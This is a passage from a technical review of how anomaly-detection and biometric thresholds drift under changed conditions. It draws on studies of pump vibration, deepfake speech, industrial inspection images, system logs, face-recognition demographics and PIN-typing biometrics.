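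The fourth row shows the shift that is most dangerous to leave unattended. When all scores fall, false alarms almost disappear, which operators may take as good news, but the share of attacks that get through rises from 25% to 63%.

The FAR after a reset also can't be fully predicted from the AUC. The AUC is almost the same in the third and fifth rows, but the FAR after resetting is 63% in one and 95% in the other. Doubling the spread stretches the upper tail of the genuine scores, which is where the threshold has to be set.

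Pooling inputs from different conditions can lower the AUC even when the ranking within each condition is unchanged, so a misplaced threshold can look like a worse ranking. If half of the inputs come from the original condition and half from the one in which every score is 1 higher, the AUC is 98.3% within each condition but 97.1% over the pooled inputs. A single threshold with an overall FRR of 1% accepts 35% of attacks, while separate thresholds with an FRR of 1% in each condition would accept 25%.

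### New frequencies within the same region

Sometimes genuine inputs keep the same range, and only how often each kind occurs changes. For example, a pump might run at low speed more often in winter but sound the same at each speed as before. SVDD suits this kind of change because it fits a boundary around the genuine data and does not estimate how common each kind of input is.

A threshold at the edge of the genuine range can remain valid because the bound is multiplicative. If the acceptance region contains every possible genuine input, the old FRR is zero, and B × 0 is zero however much the frequencies change, as long as B is finite. A detector that rejects the least likely inputs lacks this protection. Suppose that 96% of genuine readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 4% between 2 and 3. At an FRR of 5%, such a detector rejects the whole rarer group and about 1% of the common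 one. If the two groups later become equally common, its FRR rises to 50.5%. A detector that accepts both intervals has an FRR of 0% before and after the change, but its acceptance region is about twice as large, so it accepts about twice as many uniformly spread anomalies.

Tax and Duin tested the idea on a submersible water pump. The fullest account is in Tax's 2001 doctoral thesis, *One-Class Classification*, which has the same title as the 2013 review mentioned earlier. The researchers used vibration sensors to record the pump on a test bed at five speeds from 46 to 54 Hz and three loads from 2.5 to 3.3 kW. They summarised the frequency spectrum of each recording with 64 numbers. They also recorded the pump with a loose foundation, an imbalance and a failed bearing.

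They compared SVDD with two density models, a single normal distribution and a Parzen window estimate, and with a nearest-neighbour method. The nearest-neighbour method scores an input by comparing its distance to the closest training sample with that sample's distance to its own closest neighbour. They trained each method on five selections of the normal recordings. Every test covered all 15 combinations of speed and load and used at least 213 normal and 666 faulty recordings.

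| Speeds in training (Hz) | Loads in training (kW) | Combinations sampled | Training samples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46, 48, 50, 52, 54 | 2.5, 2.9, 3.3 | 15 of 15 | 216 | Nearest neighbour best, SVDD good |
| 46, 50, 54 | 2.9, 3.3 | 6 of 15 | 83 | SVDD good, the others much worse |
| 46, 54 | 2.5, 3.3 | 4 of 15 | 64 | SVDD still good, the others poor |
| 50 | 2.5, 2.9, 3.3 | 3 of 15 | 41 | All poor, SVDD slightly ahead |
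| 46, 48, 50, 52, 54 | 2.9 | 5 of 15 | 78 | Nearest neighbour best, SVDD relatively poor |

Tax and Duin's 2004 article reports that SVDD outperformed the density models in almost all cases and failed worst when the training data covered a single speed. The thesis also reports the single-speed failure, but its other results are less favourable to SVDD. SVDD gained little over the density models when the training data included all the combinations, and the nearest-neighbour method beat it when the data covered a single load.

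SVDD succeeded most clearly when trained on the four corner settings, which combined the lowest and highest speeds with the lowest and highest loads. If all 15 combinations are equally common in use, 73% of genuine inputs come from settings absent from training. The additive bound would allow almost any FRR, but SVDD still described the normal recordings well. The Parzen and nearest-neighbour methods failed because they treated the gaps between the sampled settings as abnormal. With six settings in training, even thresholds meant to accept all normal inputs accepted only half of the normal test recordings. The Gaussian model failed by accepting everything, including faults, because 83 samples are too few to estimate the 2,080 separate entries in its covariance matrix well.

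SVDD could bridge the gaps because a sphere with a wide kernel also encloses the space between its support vectors. This looked like a defect in the five-point example, but it helped with the pump because the vibrations at intermediate speeds and loads evidently lay between those at the extremes. However, SVDD would also accept a fault whose vibrations fell in that space.

The choice of settings in the training data mattered more than their number. SVDD did worse when trained on the single-load selection than on the four corners, even though the single-load selection had more settings (five) and more samples (78). Tax attributes this to the small sample, and the training data did contain clusters of only a few samples each. But the corner selection was even smaller, so the missing loads probably contributed too.

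The single-speed result is harder to interpret because that selection had the fewest samples and the researchers reduced its 64 features to five. The same reduction also hurt the methods when the training data covered all the settings. Still, a change of speed presumably moves the peaks of a vibration spectrum to other frequencies, and recordings at 50 Hz alone do not show where they will go. All of this evidence comes from one pump on a test bed.

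With a small training set, SVDD's estimated FRR can't go very low even when genuine inputs haven't changed, because some training samples must always support the boundary. In an artificial test in the thesis, even the widest kernels needed about three support vectors with two features and five with five features, so the estimated FRR was at least about 6% and 10% respectively.

A boundary method can therefore tolerate large changes in how often the sampled conditions occur, and SVDD with a wide kernel can sometimes cover conditions between them. This tolerance does not extend to genuine inputs outside the region the method has learned. B is unlimited there, and a healthy pump running at an unfamiliar speed can look as anomalous as a broken one.

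## How far did genuine-only thresholds drift in measured systems?

A threshold that rejected 0.61% of genuine speech on one benchmark rejected 20% on a later one. The bounds on the FRR allow a change of that size but can't be used to predict it, so researchers have to measure it by fixing a threshold and testing it on genuine inputs collected under other conditions. They have done this most fully for speech, and less so for photographs of manufactured parts and for computer logs.

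### Speech from a later benchmark

The detector that Niekurzak and colleagues tested without fakes is built on WavLM Base+, a speech network trained on large collections of recordings. They left its weights unchanged. For each clip, they took the network's activations at four depths, averaged them over time to get 768 numbers per depth, and measured the Mahalanobis distance from the genuine training clips at each depth. With 768 features, the covariance matrix has 295,296 separate entries, too many to estimate well from 2,580 clips, so they used a shrinkage estimate, which pulls the matrix towards a simpler one. They then put the four distances on a common scale and averaged them to get the anomaly score.

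The training and calibration clips came from the 2019 edition of ASVspoof, a series of public challenges in detecting fake speech. The researchers applied the frozen detector and threshold to a test set of 611,829 clips from the 2021 edition, about 96% of them fake. The newer set has different source recordings and speech generators, and it includes lossy compression formats (codecs).

| Measure | 2019 test set | 2021 test set |
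|---|---|---|
| FRR at the frozen threshold | 0.61% | 20.23% |
| Fakes caught at the frozen threshold | 60.1% | 74.8% |
| AUC | 96.6% | 84.5% |
| EER | 8.45% | 22.12% |
| Fakes caught at an FRR of 5% | 88.7% | 15.2% |
| Fakes caught at an FRR of 1% | 69.2% | 1.5% |

The FRR rose 33-fold, so a safety margin for B = 5 would have been far too small. The detector also caught more fakes because their scores had risen, so anyone looking only at the detection rate would have seen an improvement. If one clip in a hundred were fake, the share of rejected clips that were fake would have fallen from 50% to under 4%.

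Niekurzak and colleagues then used the true labels to move the threshold to the 99th percentile of the new genuine scores. This brought the FRR back to 1%, but the detector caught only about 1.5% of fakes, barely more than the 1% that random scores would catch. The AUC was still 84.5% because most fakes scored higher than a typical genuine clip, but a strict FRR limit puts the threshold in the extreme upper tail of the genuine scores, and few fakes scored that high.

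Labelled fakes would not have led to a better threshold, because they carry no information about how genuine speech will change. A threshold set at the EER of the 2019 development data, fakes included, rejected 9.1% of genuine clips and caught 91.9% of fakes on the 2019 test set. On the 2021 set, it caught 98.4% of fakes but rejected 49.9% of genuine clips.

The codec explains only part of the differences between genuine clips. At the frozen threshold, the FRR ranged from 18.5% for high-quality OGG files to 25.3% for clips that had gone through both MP3 and M4A. This seven-point gap is small next to the overall rise of almost 20 points. The EER also varied little between codecs, from about 20% to 23%. Compression in general could still account for much of the rise, since it may affect every codec group similarly. Niekurzak and colleagues say they cannot separate the causes because the recordings,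 generators and codecs all changed together.

### Other detectors on the same speech

The same study ran several other detectors on the same WavLM activations. One was a one-class SVM with a Gaussian kernel and ν = 0.05. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, reduced its input to 128 features per depth. Another detector scored each clip by its distance to the five nearest training clips. The supervised detector had a trainable network on top of WavLM and was trained on labelled real and fake clips from 2019.

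| Detector | EER, 2019 | EER, 2021 | Fakes caught at 1% FRR, 2019 | Fakes caught at 5% FRR, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five nearest neighbours, 128 features | 21.4% | 28.7% | 20.9% | 9.8% |
| One-class SVM, 128 features | 15.5% | 26.1% | 23.0% | 8.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance, 128 features | 12.4% | 25.1% | 43.7% | 8.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance, all 768 features | 8.5% | 22.1% | 69.2% | 15.2% |
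| Supervised detector | 7.9% | 14.9% | 79.4% | 58.6% |

The shift reduced the Mahalanobis distance's advantage over the one-class SVM, using the same 128 features, from 3.1 points of EER on the 2019 set to 1.1 on the 2021 set. It also removed the benefit of combining several depths. On the 2019 set, the four depths together had an EER of 8.45%, against 9.22% for the earliest one alone, but on the 2021 set both had an EER of about 22.1%. Niekurzak and colleagues report the FRR at a frozen threshold only for the best genuine-only detector, so it is unclear how far the one-class SVM's boundary drifted.

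The supervised detector held up much better, with its EER rising by 7.1 points compared with 13.7 for the best genuine-only detector. At an FRR of 5% it still caught 58.6% of the newer fakes. This counts against a common argument for training on genuine samples alone, that a detector trained on old fakes will learn their quirks and fail on new ones. Some of what this detector learned from the old fakes evidently carried over. But the evidence comes from one supervised model on one pair of benchmarks, and at an FRR of 1% it caught only 16.0% of the 2021 fakes, down from 79.4%.

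### Resetting the speech threshold from unlabelled clips

An operator usually has no labels for incoming clips. Niekurzak and colleagues simulated this by mixing half of the genuine test clips with a chosen share of fakes and setting a new threshold from the mixture's scores. They measured the FRR on the other half of the genuine clips and repeated the procedure with ten random seeds.

Two rules were compared. The first sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of the incoming scores, as if every clip were genuine. The second measures how far the original threshold lay above the median score of the calibration clips, in units of their median absolute deviation (the typical distance of a score from the median). It then places the new threshold at the same relative distance above the median of the incoming scores, which changes little when a small share of the clips are fake.

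These are the results on the 2019 test set, where the original threshold had an FRR of 0.65% and caught 60.1% of fakes:

| Fakes among incoming clips | Fakes caught, percentile rule | Fakes caught, median rule | FRR, percentile rule | FRR, median rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70.7% | 66.7% | 1.18% | 0.89% |
| 1% | 53.0% | 65.9% | 0.52% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 17.2% | 62.3% | 0.13% | 0.72% |
| 10% | 9.2% | 57.1% | 0.07% | 0.58% |
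| 25% | 3.6% | 34.9% | 0.05% | 0.17% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 4.7% | 0.02% | 0.07% |

When the rules updated on a stream with no fakes, both caught more fakes than the original threshold, because that threshold had been slightly too strict about false alarms. The percentile rule failed quickly once fakes entered the stream, since a few high-scoring fakes are enough to raise the 99th percentile. The median rule was useful until about 5% of the stream was fake, and at 10% it did slightly worse than keeping the original threshold.

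On the 2021 set, the percentile rule kept the FRR near 1% at every level of contamination, including the natural mix of 96% fakes. It did so only because fakes were almost as rare as genuine clips among the highest scores, so adding them hardly moved the threshold. The detection rate stayed at about 1.5%, the same as with true labels. Niekurzak and colleagues conclude that a system in this state needs a new model of genuine speech.

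### Noise and compression in photographs of parts

Smaller changes can also affect the FRR. Thai and Nguyen tested their leave-one-out thresholds with four or eight clean reference images of each product. They used 15 product categories from MVTec AD, a standard set of photographs for industrial inspection, and 12 from VisA, a similar dataset. They altered the test images in one of four ways, including Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5% of the brightness range and JPEG compression at a quality setting of 60.

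The target FRR was 20%. With four reference images, the rule's level can be exactly 20%. With eight, the possible levels are multiples of 1/9, so the highest one within the target is 11.1%.

| Change to the test images | MVTec AD, 4 references | MVTec AD, 8 references | VisA, 4 references | VisA, 8 references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 21.9% | 13.9% | 14.4% | 9.4% |
| Brightness and contrast | 21.4% | 13.3% | 14.6% | 9.8% |
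| Gaussian noise | 34.1% | 28.1% | 13.3% | 8.1% |
| JPEG compression | 33.6% | 24.8% | 14.5% | 10.4% |

With four references, the FRR on MVTec AD was 21.2% on clean images and 34.1% under noise. Blur and the change in brightness added almost nothing. Doubling the number of references lowered the FRR under noise to 28.1%, but the effective level fell further, from 20% to 11.1%, so the FRR rose from 1.7 to 2.5 times that level. Adding references lets more images through because the detector rejects an image only if it scores above every reference, but clean references still contain no examples of noise.

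FRR varied widely between products. Under noise, with four references, the median category had an FRR of 21.5%, but a quarter of the categories had rates of about 48% or more. A factory that knew only the overall rate of 34.1% would overestimate false alarms on some production lines and greatly underestimate them on others.

Thai and Nguyen also paired each altered image with its clean original to measure how far the score moved. In the median MVTec AD category, noise raised genuine scores by about 4%, and the FRR rose by 3.3 points. On VisA, the median change in both was close to zero. Categories whose scores moved further tended to have larger increases in FRR, with a rank correlation of 0.83 on MVTec AD for noise with four references. The researchers acknowledge that part of this correlation arises because the FRR is computed from the same scores. They do not explain why the network's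 features respond to noise on one dataset and not on the other.

Noise raised the false alarm rate without improving detection. The detector caught 88.0% of defects on clean images and 87.3% under noise. Lowering the FRR to its clean value would also lower the detection rate, so noise damaged the ranking at least slightly, but the size of the damage can't be determined from these figures.

### New lighting on a production line

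Noise added by a computer only crudely imitates changes in a factory, such as aging lamps and stray light. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) therefore provides photographs of eight kinds of product, including walnuts, vials and sheet metal, under several lighting conditions. The training and validation images show only defect-free products under regular lighting. One private test set uses the same lighting, and a second shows the same scenes with lighting chosen at random from the four to six conditions for that product.

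MVTec AD 2 also makes participants commit to a threshold. They upload maps that mark each pixel as normal or defective, and the server compares these with hidden labels. Inspection studies often report the best result over all possible thresholds instead, and finding it requires labelled defects. Cools, Stassin and Mahmoudi (2026) argue in *The Threshold Paradox* that calibrating on the test set in this way introduces bias.

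The score is the pixel-level F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of marked pixels that are defective) and recall (the share of defective pixels that are marked). Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Reality*, report these results from a public challenge on the dataset:

| Method | F1, regular lighting | F1, mixed lighting | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
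| MSFlow | 21.8% | 9.0% | 59% |
| SimpleNet | 17.7% | 8.7% | 51% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4% | 8.0% | 48% |
| RD++ | 19.2% | 16.7% | 13% |
| ISVL (challenge winner) | 53.8% | 51.4% | 4% |

The first four are earlier methods that served as baselines. Some individual products did much worse than the averages. *RoBiS* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces per-product results in which EfficientAD's F1 on rice fell from 15.0% to 0.5% and MSFlow's F1 on fabric fell from 22.0% to 4.1%. The mixed set also includes images taken under regular lighting, so the drops understate the effect of unfamiliar lighting alone.

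F1 combines the two kinds of error, so these figures do not show whether the detectors marked sound areas as defective or missed defects. They also do not give the FRR, the share of sound products a factory would reject. A measure that needs no threshold suggests that the ranking also got worse. *SuperAD* (2025), which describes another challenge entry, reports that the AU-PRO of MSFlow fell by 51.1% under mixed lighting. AU-PRO measures how much of each defect a method finds, averaged over a range of low false-positive rates, so no new threshold could have restored the original performance.

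The better challenge entries reduced the problem by making the genuine data more varied. Li and colleagues, who came second, added noise to half of their training images and made them up to about 15% brighter or 13% darker. This required no defective samples and resembles training the pump detector on the extremes of speed and load. Alone, it raised F1 at the best possible threshold by only 1.9 points, from 33.6% to 35.5%. Their full system had an F1 of 51.0% under regular lighting and 46.5% under mixed lighting. The comparison is not entirely fair because they used a larger segmentation model for the regular-lighting test set, which a factory could not do without knowing in advance which images had unusual lighting.

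Li and colleagues also report an image-level F1, which measures how well the detector identifies images with any defect. It was 79.6% under regular lighting and 79.9% under mixed lighting. In the public part of the test data, each product has 15 defective images and between 4 and 12 sound ones per lighting condition, so a detector that rejected every image would score between 71% and 88%. If the private sets have a similar composition, we can infer almost nothing about the FRR from the steady F1.

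A change of lighting can harm a detector's ranking of whole images less than its ability to locate defects. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) tested two versions of a newer detector separately under each lighting condition. Underexposure lowered the image-level AUC by 2.6 points in one version and 4.0 in the other, and overexposure raised it slightly in both. In one of the added-light conditions, the AU-PRO, which measures defect localization, fell by 4.3 and 9.3 points, while the image-level AUC fell by 5.1 and 1.7. Each condition had few defect-free images, so changes of a few points may be due to chance.

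Cao, Nghiem and colleagues (2026), in *NFAD*, offer an explanation for the damage to the ranking. They altered the brightness, colour, shading and background of normal images and found the 32 main directions, out of 768, in which a network's features moved. Their detector scores the part of an image's features that a model of normal images cannot reconstruct. On a benchmark with changed lighting, background and viewpoint, the 32 directions held 42.0% of this signal in defective patches and 42.1% in normal patches, compared with about 4.2% expected for random directions. A defect and a change of lighting therefore push the features in much the same directions, so the detector cannot tell them apart by direction alone. Removing the 32 directions from every image gave an AUC of 91.0% on that benchmark, but AUC measures ranking and does not show whether a threshold would hold.

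### A threshold that held

Ahmed (2026), in *RankShift*, set thresholds for computer logs and got almost exactly the false-alarm rates requested. The detector divides a log into windows and counts how often each type of event occurs. If type i makes up a share qᵢ of the events in a set of normal reference windows and a share pᵢ of the window under test, the anomaly score is

s = Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²/qᵢ

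The score rises when the mix of events changes, even if the total number stays the same. For example, if one source's share of failed sign-ins grows from 2% to 30%, it adds 0.28²/0.02 = 3.92 to the score. The threshold comes from conformal p-values computed on normal calibration windows.

Ahmed tested the method on three public logs. HDFS comes from a distributed file system, and each sample contains the events for one block of data. BGL and Thunderbird come from supercomputers, and their samples are windows of one hour and one minute, respectively.

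| Log | FRR at a 1% target | FRR at a 5% target | FRR at a 10% target | Anomalies caught at a 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDFS | 1.0% | 4.1% | 9.8% | 100% |
| BGL | 0.6% | 3.8% | 8.0% | 76.0% |
| Thunderbird | 0.8% | 4.6% | 9.4% | 21.3% |

The thresholds held because of how Ahmed divided the data. For BGL and Thunderbird, Ahmed drew the reference, calibration and test windows at random from the normal windows in the second half of the log. A calibration window could be the hour before or after a test window, so any gradual change in the system affected both groups equally. Ahmed also divided the HDFS data at random. Random division makes the scores exchangeable, so the calibration rule guarantees that the thresholds hold. The test shows that the rule works on real scores with many ties and irregular distributions, but it does not measure drift.

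A deployed monitor has to use past normal windows as its reference. Ahmed came closer to this condition when measuring ranking on BGL. The AUC was 92.3% with a random split, but 69.9% with the first half of the log as the reference and the whole second half as the test. An autoencoder trained on the same first half had an AUC of 86.4%, so the drop also depended on the choice of score. On Thunderbird, the older reference did no obvious harm, with an AUC of 98.3%. Ahmed does not report the FRR of a threshold calibrated on the first half and tested on the second.

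Under this formula, an old reference could cause false alarms. If a harmless type of message made up 0.01% of the reference events and a software update raises its share to 5%, it adds about 25 to the score, more than six times as much as the suspicious sign-ins in the earlier example. Ahmed recommends refreshing both the reference and the calibration scores when normal behaviour changes permanently.

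The method's sensitivity also depends on what the anomalies look like. Ahmed moved events between categories in normal BGL windows without changing the totals. The AUC was 78.7% when the events moved into previously rare categories and 39.8% when they moved into common ones. In the second case, the altered windows tended to look more normal than the originals, and setting a threshold from normal windows would not have revealed this.

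### Comparing the size of the drift

| Case | What changed | Target FRR | FRR before the change | FRR after the change | Effect on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Recordings, generators and codecs | 1% | 0.61% | 20.2% | AUC fell from 96.6% to 84.5% |
| MVTec AD, four references | Gaussian noise | 20% | 21.2% | 34.1% | Detection fell from 88.0% to 87.3% despite the higher FRR |
| MVTec AD 2, MSFlow | Lighting | Not stated | Not measured | Not measured | AU-PRO fell by 51.1% |
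| BGL log, random split | Nothing | 5% | 3.8% | No change to test | AUC 92.3% |
| BGL log, older reference | Later period of operation | Not stated | Not measured | Not measured | AUC 69.9% |

The increases in FRR are hard to compare directly because the targets differ. By the additive bound, the total variation distance between the old and new scores was at least 19.6% for speech and, on average over products and reference sets, at least 12.9% for the noisy photographs. If we roughly assume that the scores are normally distributed and only their mean moved, the speech scores moved by about 1.7 standard deviations and the photograph scores by about 0.4. With a target of 1%, the shift in the photographs would have raised the FRR to only about 2.6%. With a target of 20%, the shift in speech would have raised it to about 80%. For the same small shift, the FRR increases by a larger factor under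 a strict target but by more percentage points under a lenient one.

Ranking got worse in every case where researchers measured it under a substantial change and found a clear effect on the threshold or the F1. It held up on Thunderbird, where the older reference made little difference, and image-level ranking changed only modestly in the reproduction of INP-Former. Worse ranking is easiest to miss when the FRR is on target. The speech detector with its threshold reset from true labels and the log detector in Ahmed's random split both had calibration scores from the same conditions as their test scores, and both met their FRR targets. The log detector caught 76% of BGL anomalies at an FRR of 3.8%, while the speech detector let 98.5% of fakes through at an FRR of 1%.

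## Do limits on false acceptance survive new populations, sensors and impostors?

Developers usually set thresholds for face and fingerprint matchers to hold the FAR, rather than the FRR as in the speech and inspection detectors. These matchers are not one-class detectors, because their developers train them on labelled samples from many people and can test them on as many impostors as they can recruit. But a matcher in use still compares each score with one fixed threshold, so its FAR limit may also fail when the inputs change. No threshold can limit the FAR against every possible impostor, so any such limit applies only to impostors like those in the test.

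### Setting a threshold from impostors

A matcher compares a new sample with a stored one and returns a similarity score. Reversing the sign of this score gives an anomaly score. Testers collect scores for zero-effort impostors by taking samples from many people and comparing each person's sample with everyone else's stored reference.

The testers can then apply the calibration rule with the two classes swapped. For a target FAR of β and n impostor scores, the system accepts an input only if it scores below the k-th lowest impostor score, where k = ⌊β(n + 1)⌋. This keeps the average FAR at or below β, provided that new impostors are exchangeable with those tested. With 99,999 impostor scores and a target of 1 in 10,000, k is 10, so the system accepts nine of the tested impostor scores. With fewer than 9,999 scores at the same target, k is zero and the system has to reject everyone.

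The people who supply the impostor scores should not also appear in the training data. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (George, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) divides people into separate training, validation and test groups, chooses the threshold on the validation group and keeps it fixed for testing. It aims for a false acceptance rate of about 1 in 10,000 where there are enough impostor comparisons, and says that operators of real systems target rates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million.

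### How many impostor trials a limit needs

The formula that gave 299 genuine samples for an FRR of 1% also gives the number of impostor trials that must all fail to support a FAR limit:

| FAR limit | Trials for 95% confidence | Trials for 80% confidence | People needed for 95%, comparing each pair once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 161 | 25 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 16,094 | 246 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 160,943 | 775 |
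| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | 1,609,438 | 2,449 |

The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that sets standards for signing in without passwords, bases its certification tests on this arithmetic. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) limit false acceptances to 1 in 10,000 at the two levels with the larger tests and require at least 245 test subjects. Comparing every pair once gives 29,890 trials. If none produces a false acceptance, the "rule of 3" gives an upper 95% bound of 3/29,890, or about 0.01%. FIDO certifies at 80% confidence, which lowers the bound to 0.0054%.

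A product can also pass with a few false acceptances. In FIDO's simulation, 245 subjects each made five attempts, which gave 298,900 impostor comparisons. A product could accept up to 23 of them and still meet the limit at 80% confidence, or up to 17 at 95%. Microsoft uses a much more cautious formula. For a FAR of 1 in 100,000 at 96% confidence, the *Windows Hello biometric requirements* call for 2.5 million comparisons, while the formula behind the table would need about 322,000 with no false acceptances.

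All these counts are valid only if the trials are independent, but one person takes part in 244 of the 29,890 pairs. FIDO therefore has laboratories estimate the FAR by bootstrapping. They draw people at random from the test group, with replacement, recalculate the rate, and repeat both steps at least 1,000 times. Bootstrapping cannot correct for kinds of people who are missing from the group. FIDO lets up to four fingers of one person count as separate subjects, so a fingerprint test may involve only 123 people. If 1% of users had prints that many strangers could match, a random group of 123 would include none of them 29% of the time.

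FIDO takes its procedures largely from the ISO/IEC testing standards. The laboratory measures the FAR and the FRR at the threshold the vendor sets. The test environment must resemble the intended use, and each of three adult age bands must supply 25% to 40% of the subjects, with nobody under 18. The laboratory also tests 14 kinds of fake separately, and the limit for each kind is 15% or 7%, depending on the certification level. A certified product may therefore accept 1 in 10,000 impostors who make no effort to imitate the user, and up to 15% of those who use a particular kind of fake.

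### One threshold, different populations

A FAR measured over a mixed population is an average across its groups. Suppose a matcher accepts 1 in 20,000 impostors from a group that supplies 95% of the trials and 1 in 1,000 from a group that supplies the other 5%. Its overall FAR is 0.00975%, just inside a limit of 1 in 10,000. At a site where all the impostors come from the second group, the FAR is 0.1%, ten times the limit, although neither the matcher nor the threshold has changed.

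Differences of this size occur in practice. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reports how the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 mostly commercial face recognition algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from police records, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. At a fixed threshold, the false match rate, which is the share of comparisons between two different people that the algorithm accepts, often varied between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. The share of genuine pairs rejected usually varied by less than a factor of 3.

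In the good-quality application photographs, false matches were most common among people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China reversed the pattern for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data plays a part. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men. Rates were also higher among older adults and children, but FIDO's tests include no children. However, some algorithms for searching a database showed no detectable difference in false positive rates between groups.

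False acceptance rates depend as much on how impostors are paired with targets as on which people are tested. Grother and colleagues cite a study for the US Department of Homeland Security in which impostors matched to their targets by age, sex and race succeeded about a hundred times as often as randomly paired ones. A thief with several stolen identity cards would presumably pick one showing somebody similar, even without making any further effort to imitate that person.

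NIST now tests on pairs of people matched by sex, age group and region of birth. In the table in its *FRTE Demographics*, last updated on 5 March 2025, each algorithm's threshold gives an overall false match rate of 0.00003, or 1 in 33,000. For each algorithm, NIST lists the lowest and highest rates among five regions, five age groups and two sexes, and the ratio between them. At that overall rate, a hundredfold ratio could mean 1 in 330,000 for one group and 1 in 3,300 for another. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* explains that the ratio can make an algorithm with a near-zero rate for one group and a low rate for another look worse than one that is less accurate for both.

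NIST attributes the differences to score distributions that are shifted between groups. When the limit is strict, even a small shift can greatly change the FAR. If impostor scores are normally distributed and the FAR is 1 in 10,000, shifting the scores 0.63 standard deviations towards the acceptance region multiplies the FAR by 10, and shifting them 1.39 standard deviations multiplies it by 100.

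An operator can tighten the threshold until the worst-affected group meets the limit, but this makes false rejection more likely for every genuine user. If genuine scores are also normal, with the same standard deviation and an FRR of 1%, removing a tenfold excess in the false match rate raises the FRR to 4.5%, and removing a hundredfold excess raises it to 17.5%. Many academic studies hide the problem by setting a separate threshold for each group so that all groups have the same false match rate. Grother and colleagues object that most deployed systems use one threshold for everyone.

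Certifying each group separately would take far larger tests. FIDO offers an optional check across age, sex and skin tone, with at least 50 people per group, but the check covers only the FRR. Fifty people form 1,225 pairs, too few to support a FAR limit below about 0.24%. For one set of police photographs, NIST ran 3 million impostor comparisons for each combination of race and sex.

### Recognising people by how they type a PIN

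Behavioural systems are closer to the one-class detectors of the earlier sections, because a phone that learns how its owner types has only the owner's entries to learn from. Wassenaar (2025), in *Behavioural Biometrics for PIN Authentication*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested SVDD and two rival methods in this setting. All the participants typed the same five-digit PIN on their phones. The phone recorded where and for how long each finger touched the screen, the area of contact and the pauses between digits, 24 numbers in all.

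Nine people made at least 50 correct entries. Wassenaar trained each person's profile on 80% of that person's entries, tested it on the other 20% and on everyone else's entries, and repeated this 100 times. The table below gives the results with SVDD's constant C fixed at 0.05 for everyone, and adds the ν that this C implies, 1/(0.05N) for N training entries.

| Profile | Training entries | Implied ν | Owner's entries rejected | Highest share of another person's entries accepted |
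|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 200 | 10% | 12% | 62% |
| User 2 | 49 | 41% | 43% | 0% |
| User 3 | 190 | 11% | 14% | 0% |
| User 4 | 71 | 28% | 38% | 4% |
| User 5 | 56 | 36% | 44% | 0% |
| User 6 | 50 | 40% | 44% | 9% |
| User 7 | 447 | 4% | 6% | 33% |
| User 8 | 157 | 13% | 15% | 0% |
| User 9 | 83 | 24% | 29% | 0% |

The FRR follows ν fairly closely, as the theory predicts, but the FAR does not. Profiles 1, 3 and 8 had almost the same ν and similar FRRs, but profile 1 accepted 62% of user 8's entries, while profiles 3 and 8 accepted essentially no entries from other users. User 8 could often pass as user 1, but not the reverse. The FAR averaged only 1.9% over all 72 pairings of a profile with another user, so a designer who looked only at the average would have missed the problem.

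The rival methods also let user 8 in. One, k-MEB, finds the smallest ball that contains all but k of the training entries. The other fits a normal distribution and rejects the least likely entries.

| Method for user 1's profile | Owner's entries rejected | User 8's entries accepted |
|---|---|---|
| k-MEB, leaving out 5% of training entries | 9% | 69% |
| Normal distribution, rejecting 5% of training entries | 9% | 53% |
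| Normal distribution, rejecting 10% of training entries | 15% | 9% |
| SVDD, C = 0.05 | 12% | 62% |
| SVDD, C = 0.02 | 27% | 4% |

Choosing C = 0.02 solved the problem but rejected more than a quarter of the owner's entries. Wassenaar found this setting by looking at the other users' results and acknowledges that a phone in use would have no FAR to tune on. With only its owner's data, a phone would have had no reason to treat profile 1 differently from profile 3. The thesis's main finding, that tuned profiles usually accept more than 80% of the owner's entries and at most 10% of any other user's, also relies on the other users' results.

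### New devices and later sessions

The Delft test may also have underestimated the FAR for someone who has stolen a phone. Wassenaar's participants typed on their own phones, which included Samsung and Google models, so the detectors may have told the phones apart instead of the people, whereas a thief would be using the owner's phone. *FETA* (2022), which examines how researchers test touch-based authentication, lists mixing phone models among common mistakes. The thesis also found that contact area helped considerably in telling users apart, and phones may measure it differently.

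A second phase of the study shows that a profile can reject its owner after the keypad layout changes. Each user now had a keypad with the digits in a different order. Two participants had trouble with their phones and had to continue with a new layout. With C = 0.05, the first participant's old profile accepted 75% of their entries on the old layout and none on the new one. The second participant's old profile accepted 89% on the old layout and 44% on the new one. It also accepted 33% of another participant's entries, so after the change it barely distinguished its owner from that person.

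Keystroke research has the same difficulty with new populations and equipment. Killourhy and Maxion, in *Keystroke Dynamics*, published timing data from 51 typists with their 2009 comparison of anomaly detectors, which gave later researchers a common test. Performance on one dataset may not carry over to another. *Impact of Data Breadth and Depth on Performance of Siamese Neural Network* (2025) describes a model that had an EER of 26.8% on a dataset it had not trained on, while the best method developed on that dataset had an EER of 7.9%. The two methods differ, so the change of dataset does not explain the whole gap. Still, an EER of 26.8% means the model separated genuine users from impostors poorly on the new data, and a new threshold could not have fixed that.

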